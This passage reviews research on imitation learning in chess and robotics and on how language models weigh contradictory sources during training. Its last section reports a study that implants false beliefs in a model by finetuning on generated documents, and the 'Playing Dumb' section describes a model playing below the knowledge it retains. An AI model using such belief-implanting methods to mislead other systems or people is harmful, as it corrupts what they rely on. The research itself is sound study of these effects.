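Developers can also supply the rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, describe Allie, a network with 355 million weights that they trained on 91 million Lichess games. Each game in the training data starts with two tokens that encode the players' ratings. A separate token for every possible rating would have left few games for each, so the network learns one token for a rating of 500 and another for 3,000, and the developers blend the two. For a player rated $k$, the token is

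$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A rating of 1,500 gives $\gamma=0.6$, which mixes 60 per cent of the weak token with 40 per cent of the strong one. The developers also selected the games so that each 100-point rating band supplied about the same number. Otherwise, games between weaker players would have dominated the training data because there were more of them.

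The team then put several versions of Allie and a rival system online, where they played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. When Allie drew its moves from its predictions for a player of the opponent's rating, it matched weak opponents well, performing at 1,134 against people rated around 1,100. But it performed at only 2,136 against people rated around 2,500. Setting the token to 2,500 and always playing the most probable move raised this only to 2,260.

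Search, in which the program explores possible continuations before it chooses a move, closed the gap. Allie evaluates these continuations with its own prediction of who will win, which it learned from the results of human games. It also predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches more when that time is longer. With this method it performed at 2,528 against the players rated around 2,500. With the same average amount of search spread evenly over all moves, it reached only 2,318.

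Imitation alone therefore reproduced weak players more accurately than strong ones. This is probably because strong players often choose a move by calculating several moves ahead, and the game record contains the move but not the calculation. A network that has to predict the move in one step can learn shortcuts that agree with the calculation in many positions but fail in others.

### What Maia-2 retains when it imitates a weak player

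A model that imitates a weak player may blunder because it lacks the knowledge to find the right move, or it may have that knowledge and play badly anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities using Maia-2, another network that predicts human moves at a stated rating. It has 11 skill settings, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above, and it is trained to match the players at each level, including their mistakes.

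The team collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above it. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Because the board and the network's weights stay the same, only the skill setting can account for the change.

They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as control of particular squares, king safety and threats to individual pieces. A program can determine from the board whether each concept applies, so the correct answers are known exactly. In 93.6 per cent of the blunder positions, the weaker move fails to deal with at least one concept that the stronger move handles correctly.

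The probes did no worse at low settings, which suggests that imitating a weak player did not remove knowledge. Their average accuracy was about 96 per cent, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others.

As with Karvonen's probes, this doesn't show that the network could use the information to choose moves. Jiao and colleagues therefore froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which converts internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2 per cent of the weights. They retrained this layer separately for each of 71 concepts, using the best moves as targets, and tested it on new positions. In a second experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified the patterns of internal activity most associated with each concept.

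| Result, averaged over concepts | Original Maia-2 | Amplified concepts | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, settings below 1,200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, settings 1,800–1,999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders* | 52.5% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept* | 93.7% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

(*At settings too low for the original network to find the best move.)

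An output layer of this type can only reweight what the rest of the network has already computed, so the information it used must have been there at the low settings rather than added by retraining. Even when the team trained the layer only on internal activity from the highest setting, it found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time in the lowest band. Retraining did not make the network a stronger player in general. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. Amplifying randomly chosen patterns raised the score in the lowest band only to 16.3 per cent, so the gain from amplifying the relevant patterns did not come simply from disturbing the network.

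A model that imitates a weak player can keep the knowledge of a stronger one. This makes sense for Maia-2 because it uses the same weights at every skill setting, and strong players' moves are hard to predict without detecting threats. Detecting a threat may also help predict a beginner's move, since some threats are easier to overlook than others. Training is therefore more likely to change how the network uses this information at low settings than to remove it.

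Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 solves at higher skill settings, so their result doesn't cover positions it never solves. The concepts describe the current board rather than plans over several moves. The better move can be recovered at the output layer, but the experiment doesn't show that the skill setting normally takes effect there. Jiao and colleagues also don't claim that language models work the same way. Karvonen's games with random openings gave a similar result, though, and they came from a network that had to infer the players' strength for itself. In both cases, the model performed worse in one context than it could in another.

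### Small errors that grow

A chess position after a poor move is usually still the sort of position that other players have faced. A robot can more easily leave the demonstrations behind, as the cloned car in the first section did when it drifted out of its lane. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how costly this can be. Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps and that the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the demonstrator would encounter. In the worst case, an error at step $t$ puts it in unfamiliar territory and it acts wrongly for all the remaining steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

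$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\epsilon\,T^2$$

A model with an error rate of one in a thousand would take 0.1 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task if its errors did not spread. If each error ruins the rest of the attempt, the average can be as high as 5, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the imitator, and repeat the process. The expert still supplies all the actions, but the data now include situations that the imitator reached through its own mistakes. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger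 did better than earlier approaches.

With DAgger, the number of errors can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, but only if the expert could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. Asking the expert what to do after a mistake doesn't help if even the expert couldn't recover from it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid the growth with $T^2$ in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

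### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

An imitator can also predict a demonstrator's actions accurately for the wrong reason, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for several video frames, so when the light is on in the recordings, the driver will probably keep braking in the next frame. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings closely. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after somebody brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered does better, because it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

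*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem. The hazard ahead causes both the braking and the light, and the imitator latches on to the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never caught up. Yet in Pong, the networks given the previous action were better at predicting demonstrations held back from training.

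The same thing happened in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reanalyse. A network that received an image and the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that received only the image. When it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the image-only network, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then test different subsets in the environment, or ask an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain. An expert's recordings include both what made the expert successful and what merely happened at the same time, and an imitator can lower its training loss by copying whichever predicts the next action.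 A low loss on new recordings is therefore weak evidence that the imitator has learned the skill.

### Operators of mixed skill

The best-known test of how human demonstrators' skill affects robot learning is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called robomimic after its software. Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. The study labels two of them "better", two "okay" and two "worse", according to their experience. A single experienced operator recorded a separate set of 200 demonstrations of each task.

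They compared plain behavioural cloning, which chooses an action from the current situation alone, with a version whose network has a memory of earlier steps. The table gives the success rates for a task in which the arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
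| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Skill clearly matters when the number of demonstrations is the same. The effect of adding poor demonstrations to good ones depends on the learner. When the researchers added the worse operators' recordings to the better operators' recordings, plain cloning lost 12 points and cloning with memory gained 7. More good demonstrations would have been better still, since 200 from one experienced operator beat 300 from all six with either method. (These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best version saved during each training run, averaged over three runs.)

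One possible reason for the difference is that memory helps a network work out whose style it is following, much as a model might infer an author from the opening of a text. Two operators may approach the nut from different sides. A network given only the current moment may switch between their approaches halfway through, but with a memory of the last few movements it can continue the one it started. The study did not test this explanation directly, although on this task memory helped by 25 points with several operators and by only 5 with one.

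This seems to contradict the driving experiment, in which knowledge of the recent past made the imitator worse. The effect of extra information depends on whether it mainly reveals the demonstrator's plan or mainly offers a shortcut. Extra information also hurt in some robomimic experiments, where Mandlekar and colleagues gave the network additional readings of the arm's velocity and joints. In the simulations that supplied exact object positions, success fell by 49 to 88 per cent of its previous level. They suspect that the network overfitted to details it didn't need, which resembles causal confusion.

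Labelling the failures did not always help. In another test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one in which the arm put a can in the right place and one in which it threw the can out of the bin. Plain cloning, which did not use labels, succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Two standard methods that used reward labels marking the failures succeeded only 45 and 6 per cent of the time. A third, which also kept track of earlier steps, reached 75 per cent.

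### Estimating expertise without labels

Robomimic's researchers knew how experienced their operators were. Often nobody has that information, but the data do record who gave each demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this in a method called ILEED. It assumes that one good way of acting, $\pi$, lies behind all the demonstrations, and that each demonstrator follows it with some amount of random error. If there are $n$ possible actions, the probability that demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

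$$P_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}$$

Here $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. If one of four possible actions is right, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 takes it 92.5% of the time, and one with an expertise of 0.2 takes it 40% of the time. Expertise can vary with the situation, so someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming.

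Training adjusts $\pi$ and all the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Demonstrators who act consistently with the current estimate of $\pi$ receive higher expertise values, which gives their actions more influence on the next estimate. If every demonstrator has an expertise of 1, the method is the same as ordinary behavioural cloning.

In one simulation, the task was to cross a room without hitting moving obstacles. One demonstrator was competent and nine acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, and behavioural cloning scored 0.18. ILEED could still learn from the competent demonstrator because the other nine's actions had no pattern in common.

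The gains were smaller with demonstrations from real people. On robomimic's nut task, ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6 per cent for cloning with memory. When the data came from all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0 per cent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues also applied ILEED to chess endgames from Lichess. They sorted players into five groups by rating, but gave ILEED only the group numbers. Its estimates of expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the lowest to 0.933 for the highest, although the top two were almost identical.

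ILEED measures how well a demonstrator agrees with the pattern it has found, rather than success at the task. This works if mistakes are random. If most demonstrators shared a bad habit, ILEED could mistake the habit for correct behaviour and assign low expertise to the few people who avoided it. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of error is simple and suggest considering errors other than random noise.

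More recent work tries to avoid assuming that any demonstrator is close to ideal. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from the theory that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough. For example, a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content not to have crashed. Their method therefore uses reinforcement learning to beat each demonstration on measures such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. Somebody has to specify these measures or provide a way to learn them, and the imitator has to practise the task, so the method goes well beyond copying recordings.

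### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Developers now often take a general robot model already trained on a large collection of demonstrations and fine-tune it on recordings from the place where the robot will work. Many of these recordings come from ordinary users, and Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) warn in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that even a small share of poor ones can do disproportionate damage. Curation, the selection of demonstrations before training, has therefore become an active area of research. One recent method, CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the trained robot's performance. Another, Demo-Score, has a partly trained robot attempt the task and learns from its successes and failures. Both require the robot to act, which takes time and can be unsafe outside a simulator.

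Sojib and colleagues propose keeping the smoothest demonstrations, which takes much less computation. They split the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast components, as audio software separates low notes from high ones, and add up their power. Hesitations and sudden corrections raise the total. When they used this score to discard half of robomimic's demonstrations of the nut task, the remaining ones had an average operator grade of 2.47 on a scale from 1 (worse) to 3 (better). Discarding half at random left an average of 1.99, and a perfect choice would have left 2.67. They also recorded five older adults at a retirement facility teaching a robot to open a microwave. They report that fine-tuning on the smoother recordings led to more successes than fine-tuning on all of them.

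Smoothness is a source cue because it makes a demonstrator look expert, much as clean prose makes a writer look expert. The score deliberately ignores whether the demonstration succeeded, because Sojib and colleagues reason that a failed attempt may still contain useful recoveries.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Bedi simulated a robot that carries an object to a target, spoiled 40 per cent of the demonstrations in known ways, and tested whether seven scores could identify the spoiled ones. Some had subtle defects, such as a tremor or a recording that ended early. In a separate set, the robot's gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

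No score worked well on both sets. A general method for finding outliers was almost perfect on the subtle defects but no better than chance on the dropped objects. A smoothness score did worse than chance on the dropped objects, tending to rate the harmful demonstrations above the good ones. Only the two scores that examined where the arm and object went, as well as the commands sent to the robot, reliably detected the dropped objects.

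Bedi then trained robots on the demonstrations that each score selected, using 150 every time so that quantity could not explain the differences. With the dropped-object defect, robots succeeded 36 per cent of the time after learning from an unfiltered set and 63 per cent after learning only from good demonstrations. Selecting with the best score, which compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, gave 48 per cent. The other score that detected the defect gave only 37 per cent, so finding bad demonstrations did not guarantee a better robot. Selecting for smoothness gave 27 per cent, but this could be chance, because each score had only three training runs.

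Consistent mistakes do the most harm, as with the shared misconceptions in the previous section. A tremor does less harm because it pushes the arm in different directions at different times, so much of it cancels out across demonstrations. Opening the gripper too early is the same wrong action in the same part of the task, so more data of the same kind only reinforces it.

Bedi's study is small, with one simple simulation and artificial defects. Bedi chose dropped objects as a defect partly because scores based on commands alone would struggle to detect them. The results are compatible with those of Sojib and colleagues. In their recordings, jerky movement and lack of skill usually went together, so selecting smooth demonstrations also selected skilled operators, but in Bedi's simulation a robot could move smoothly and still drop what it was carrying.

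## Training experiments with sources that contradict each other

When researchers invent the facts, they can control how often each source appears and how much other text agrees with it. If two contradictory sources appear equally often, a model that only matches frequencies will give their versions equal probability when a later question mentions neither source. A model that consistently favours one source's version must have learned something besides frequency.

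### Newspapers against novels

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people. They gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and then a second set of details that contradicted the first on every point. Each set appeared only in texts of its own style. In their examples, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 according to a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 according to a novel-style one. Each version appeared in five differently worded biographies, so both were equally common.

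The team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on these biographies. They then tested it on pairs of short, plain statements, in which $s_A$ gives the version from style A and $s_B$ the version from style B. Their preference score is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model gives $s_A$ the higher probability:

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p(s_A^{(i)})>p(s_B^{(i)})\big]$$

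A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent.

| Comparison | All facts | Birth dates | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
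| Social media over novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports or between social media and novels. Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the score falls to 59.9 per cent for newspapers over novels and to 55.7 per cent for good spelling over poor spelling.

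Plain test statements may resemble newspaper prose, and that alone could favour the newspaper version, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements written like a novel. The preference for newspapers over novels remained, with a score of 64.8 per cent. This time it was largest for degree subjects (83.5 per cent) and much smaller for birth dates (57.0 per cent), so the figures for each kind of fact depend heavily on the wording of the test.

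Three other models of about the same size also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2 to 77.3 per cent. The team tested two of these, both Chinese models, in Chinese. In the Pythia family of models, the preference grew with model size.

Formal text may state facts more clearly, so these results don't establish that the model treats it as more reliable. The newspaper biography of Olivia Hamilton begins with the date and place, while the novel surrounds them with "once upon a time" and talk of destiny. When Li and colleagues trained the model without contradictions, it learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles and answered more questions correctly at the end. They treat this as another sign of preference, but it could also be because those styles are easier to learn from.

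### Agreement with other text

Li and colleagues propose that the preference comes from pretraining. Newspaper reports usually agree with many other documents, while the events in a novel often do not. A model could learn that certain features of a text go with agreement, and later give more weight to new claims that come with those features.

Testing this requires a source cue that the model has no history with. The team had GPT-4 invent two groups of newspaper names and began biographies with "According to", followed by one of the names. They divided the invented people into two sets:

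- For people in the evidence set, a newspaper from group A and a newspaper from group B gave contradictory details. Further biographies, which named no source, supported one version or the other in a ratio that the team controlled.
- For people in the test set, there were only the two contradictory biographies, one from each group.

The model could learn which newspapers to favour only from the evidence set, and the researchers measured its preference only on the test set. When the unattributed biographies supported the two groups equally, the score stayed close to 50 per cent. As the ratio shifted towards group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's accounts of people it had no other information about. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference grew over about ten passes through the data and then levelled off.

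The model could also learn a less obvious cue. In another version, every biography cited the same invented publication, *Global News*. The citations differed only in volume number, which was below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model still learned to favour the group that agreed with more of the other biographies, although no single word distinguished the two groups.

The same method changed the model's preference for newspaper style. When unattributed biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, that preference disappeared. When they supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model favoured the novels. The styles had not changed, which counts against the idea that the model prefers formal text only because it is easier to learn from. The result doesn't prove that pretraining created the original preference in this way. Li and colleagues note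 that they lacked the resources to test this by changing the pretraining data.

An ideal predictor might well behave like this. Suppose that unattributed text has agreed with group A nine times out of ten. When the groups disagree about somebody new, the best estimate is that unattributed text about that person has about a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with group A. A question with no source is a request for unattributed text. The model could therefore favour formal sources because it has learned that unattributed text usually agrees with them, without any separate tendency to respect them.

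Because the people are invented, neither version of their lives is true, so "reliable" in this experiment means only that other documents agree with a source. The model would have shown the same preference for a newspaper whose errors were widely reprinted.

### Learning which label to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separate learning about a source from learning its new claims. Their sources are two "tags", each a random string of six characters so that neither has any prior meaning. The claims are definitions stating that a made-up alias, such as "xyz", stands for a famous person.

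Training has two stages. The first contains definitions with the reliable tag, definitions with the unreliable tag, and questions and answers about the aliases. If "xyz" is Cleopatra according to a definition with the reliable tag, the answers about "xyz" fit Cleopatra, for example by giving the occupation as queen. But if "abc" is Socrates according to a definition with the unreliable tag, the answers about "abc" fit somebody else. The definitions and questions are in separate documents, so the model has to connect them across its training data.

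The second stage contains only definitions of new aliases for different people. Some definitions have the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, with no questions from which the model could learn whether they are right. The researchers then ask the model about the new aliases. If it answers as though "bgn" is Darwin, it has internalised that definition.

They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on facts about 4,000 famous people and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random tags and aliases. After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

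The training losses on the two kinds of definition were practically the same, so the model had learned to predict both equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on one set of documents changed how the model learned from the next set.

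The effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model ignored the tags and internalised definitions according to whether the answers supported them. When 95 per cent of definitions with the reliable tag were correct, and 5 per cent of those with the unreliable tag, the tag mattered more than the evidence about the particular alias, and the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. Once a source has a good enough record, its occasional mistakes may influence a model more than correct statements from a source with a bad record.

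The effect became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because this task requires background knowledge. Without information about where Socrates lived, a model can't detect that an answer about "abc" contradicts the definition. But background knowledge isn't essential to the effect, since the team also found a weak effect in a small network trained from scratch on definitions of numbers and reproduced the effect in an image-recognition network.

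In the second stage, the team also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers don't know why. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The two-stage results therefore support a difference between tags with good and bad records, but they don't clearly show that a good record is better than no record.

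### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. One involves the gradient, which is the direction in which training would adjust the weights to improve the prediction of a particular text. If the gradient for a definition is similar to the gradient for the answer to a related question, training on the definition also improves the prediction of the answer. The first stage of training may make these two gradients more similar for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one.

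The team measured this on new definitions and questions after first-stage training only. The two gradients were indeed better aligned with the reliable tag. The team also varied the batch size, which is the number of examples that training averages over before each adjustment. Theory suggests that small batches push a network towards aligned gradients, and the effect did weaken as batches grew, almost vanishing when a single batch held nearly all the data. However, the model also became worse at the task overall, so the batch experiment is only weak support.

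The other explanation is that the model stores definitions in different places in its weights depending on their tag, and learns to retrieve only the useful ones when answering questions. If it did this by recalling which tag an alias had, a probe should find the tag in the network's activity. In the standard setup, the probe did no better than chance. The model therefore probably doesn't check a source's record while it answers. If it treats sources differently, the difference seems to arise when it learns a claim or in how it stores the claim.

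The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the definition gave the alias first and the famous name last. Definitions in the reverse order failed because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Web text seldom puts source, subject and claim in the order the effect requires, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet reproduced it on the kind of data that real models train on.

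### Correct answers against random and systematic errors

A model might favour accurate writers even without a source cue, because mistakes are more haphazard than correct answers. The mathematics of the ideal predictor left this possibility open. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests it with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears in the training data once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one condition the mistakes are random. In the other, all the mistakes on a given type of problem follow a single false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$.

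Researchers usually measure preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this can suggest a preference where there is none. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are wrong in ten different ways, all equally common. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a 50 per cent probability and each wrong answer 5 per cent. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers the same total probability.

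Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of exactly 50 per cent, however many kinds of mistake there are. A model with 86 million weights, trained on data with random errors, had a share of 59.0 per cent. In the usual comparison, the same model favoured the correct answer in 87.4 per cent of pairs. That figure exaggerates its advantage over chance about fourfold. The share was 59.4 per cent on a second set of problems made by a different generator.

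Against the consistent false rules, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size up to 86 million weights. Models favoured it in 43.5 to 48.8 per cent of comparisons. The false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities, but the range was still only 46.7 to 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The model favoured the false rule more often when that rule supplied more of the solutions. It did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when the rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when the rule supplied 80 per cent. The multiple-answer problem doesn't affect these comparisons, because the rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem.

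Larger models showed the same pattern. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights and varied the method for choosing wrong answers in the training data.

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From a table, according to a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

In the last condition, a model could learn to predict which wrong answer would appear, and the correct answer's advantage disappeared. But when Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that the table selected, the model with 474 million weights still gave the correct one 65 per cent of the probability, so it didn't prefer the false answer. The low total share may mean that these models were less sure of their arithmetic.

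There are other reasons for caution. On the main set of problems, models with fewer than 86 million weights showed no preference for correct answers. However, small models also gave some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, which could have hidden a preference. The results also differed for one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. The correct answer had a share of 55.6 per cent against this rule at 86 million weights, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. Krestnikov argued in an earlier version of the paper that more complicated false rules would lose more support, but withdrew the claim after the new measure showed no such trend.

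Even so, the main contrast agrees with the robot experiments, in which consistent mistakes did more harm than scattered ones. A school of thought that is systematically wrong may still influence a model, even if a person who makes careless mistakes loses influence.

Krestnikov's objection to pairwise comparisons does not apply to the main result of Li and colleagues. In their experiment, each person has one version per style, and both versions appear equally often. A model that matched frequencies would split its probability evenly between them and score about 50 per cent. The objection also does not explain the tag experiment, which compares how well a model learns two sets of definitions that differ only in their tags.

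Li and colleagues' scores measure how often the model gives a version the higher probability, not how much higher that probability is. A model that gave the newspaper version 51 per cent of the probability in every pair would score 100 per cent. A score of 63.9 per cent therefore shows a consistent preference for newspapers, but the preference in each pair could be slight.

### Labelling documents with their source

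Pretraining text usually doesn't include the web address it came from. If models learn which sources are worth learning from, adding the address should help them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this idea in *Physics of Language Models* with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million. Most people in the pool never appeared during training, and almost none appeared often enough for the model to learn anything about them.

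Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on useful biographies mixed with junk text. The junk reduced the amount of useful information a model could store by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When each person appeared 100 times, putting one special token at the start of every useful biography limited the reduction to twofold. With 300 appearances, the token removed the loss entirely. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn which sources are rich in knowledge without being told.

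In this experiment, "useful" text is text whose facts recur. The junk was no less accurate, had the same style, and never contradicted the useful text. When the junk instead repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without the token. The result shows that a label can help a model use its limited capacity on facts that recur, but not that the model would favour the labelled source when sources contradict each other.

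Real web addresses also help, though perhaps for a different reason. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests. A model trained without the names averaged 55.7 per cent after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to do as well.

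They then replaced each website's name with a random string that stayed the same across all of that site's documents. The average stayed at 56.7 per cent. Topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well as source names. So labels that grouped related documents were enough to produce the benefit, even without a recognisable name like Wikipedia's or any indication of where a document came from.

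Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may learn to give priority to the more useful groups, or it may better organise what it learns without any information about which groups are good. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared training with full web addresses, topic labels and a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. Only the web addresses sped up training, although a direct label of quality ought to help if models give priority to good sources. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model's average score after 100 billion. This advantage appeared when the test prompts included five worked examples and practically disappeared without them. Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the benefit.

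*Beyond URLs* (November 2025) weakens the earlier conclusion that web addresses are the only metadata that speeds up training. It reports that quality scores and topic labels also speed it up if they are fine-grained enough, while coarse ones placed before the document make no noticeable difference. A coarse score already separates good documents from bad ones, so its failure to help suggests that detailed grouping matters more than a simple mark of quality.

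The size of these gains is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues trained only one model for each experiment, and Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of removing the addresses at the end, though they used different data and tests.

Website names have a clearer effect if they also appear in the prompt. One of the models that Gao and colleagues trained answered 54.7 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly without an address, 60.9 per cent after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This resembles the chess network that played at whatever rating its first tokens specified. The address affects what sort of text the model produces, not how deeply it has learned the site's claims.

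### Famous names with the claim unchanged

None of these experiments tests whether a source's standing matters apart from its track record. The closest study is *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), which examines how to make a model believe a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, far larger than the models in the experiments on contradictory sources.

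To see whether credibility mattered, the team made four versions of the documents without changing the claim. One attributed it to well-known, credible people and institutions, and another to plausible but fictional ones. A third removed names and other signs of credibility. The fourth replaced technical terms with everyday language.

The model adopted the claim equally strongly whether the names were famous, fictional or absent. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, especially one that showed the model detailed technical accounts of the true and false versions. The researchers warn that this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so they can't tell which change weakened the belief. In other comparisons, repeating the claim clearly and consistently had a much larger effect.

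The team also tried beginning every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model could recognise from this warning that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as it had without the warning. The warning reduced belief only in blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity.

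This seems to conflict with the tag experiment, in which meaningless strings influenced what a model internalised. The difference is probably that questions in the tag experiment's training data had repeatedly agreed with one tag and contradicted the other, whereas nothing in the fine-tuning data of Slocum and colleagues confirmed or refuted the warnings. A model may be able to recognise a sign of unreliability when asked, but the sign may still not affect what it learns.

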